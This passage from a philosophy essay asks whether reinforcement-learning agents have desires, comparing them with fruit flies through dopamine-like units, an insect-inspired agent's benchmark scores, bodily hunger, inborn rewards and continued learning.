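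Even if these units do represent value, they seem closer to a forecast than a desire. A student can accurately expect to fail an exam without wanting to fail or to pass. Although the units are called "dopamine neurons", their activity does not by itself change the finished model's weights, whereas dopamine in a fly can change synapses. Their activity is therefore not the kind of learning signal the reward theory requires.

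### Agents built on insect brain plans

An agent with a more insect-like design might seem more likely to have desires. Staples (2026) built one in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, with separate modules for sensing, heading, memory and commands. The memory module imitates the Kenyon cells by keeping at most 32 of its 512 units, about 6%, active at once. Four more modules output possible movements for approaching, avoiding, exploring and keeping steady, and another part of the network sets the weight each one gets.

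Staples compared this agent with two more conventional networks of similar size in a simulated world with food, obstacles and a moving predator. Over six training runs, the insect-inspired agent scored −2,799 on average. A network with a single recurrent memory scored −3,778, and one without memory scored −4,728.

The evidence for the insect design is modest. Its scores varied more between runs than those of the other two, and its lead over the recurrent network is only about twice the standard error. It also performed poorly in absolute terms. The agent earns 10 points for food and loses at least 26 for each step very close to the predator, so a score near −2,800 suggests that it spent many steps close to the predator.

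The design also adds little to the case for desire, because it changes how the agent controls its movements rather than where its rewards come from. Staples wrote the reward formula by hand, and a standard algorithm trains the whole network. The agent has no separate dopamine signals for different compartments. It has no hunger, and each episode ends when it reaches food.

### Bodily needs, inborn rewards and continued learning

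A fly needs food to stay alive, and its hunger changes how strongly its reward neurons respond to sugar. The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* proposes that complex desires about the world must be built from simpler ones. It suggests that systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, lack this structure and so do not "really care" about anything.

Programmers could give an agent an energy level that falls over time, and stop the simulation when it reaches zero. The agent might then behave much like a hungry fly. But its energy level would matter only because the programmers had written a rule about it, whereas a fly's body uses sugar for energy. This difference is important if desires get their objects from biological functions, but irrelevant on the simple action theory.

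The fly also inherits the wiring that makes sugar rewarding. Reinforcement learning normally treats the reward function as part of the environment. By that convention, the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would belong to its environment, even though they are in its body. The boundary is partly a matter of choice, since programmers could build a fallible sugar sensor and the rule "1 for touching sugar" into the agent itself. That would weaken the main objection to Tan's argument, although the agent might behave exactly as before.

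Finally, a fly can continue to learn and forget after an experimenter has finished training it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises its field for treating learning as finding a solution to a task. If an agent stops learning once it has a solution, rewards can no longer change what it does. If the sugar disappeared from the maze, such an agent would go on turning left, while a fly that kept finding odour A without sugar would gradually lose interest in it. An artificial agent that went on learning after its release would be like the fly in this respect.
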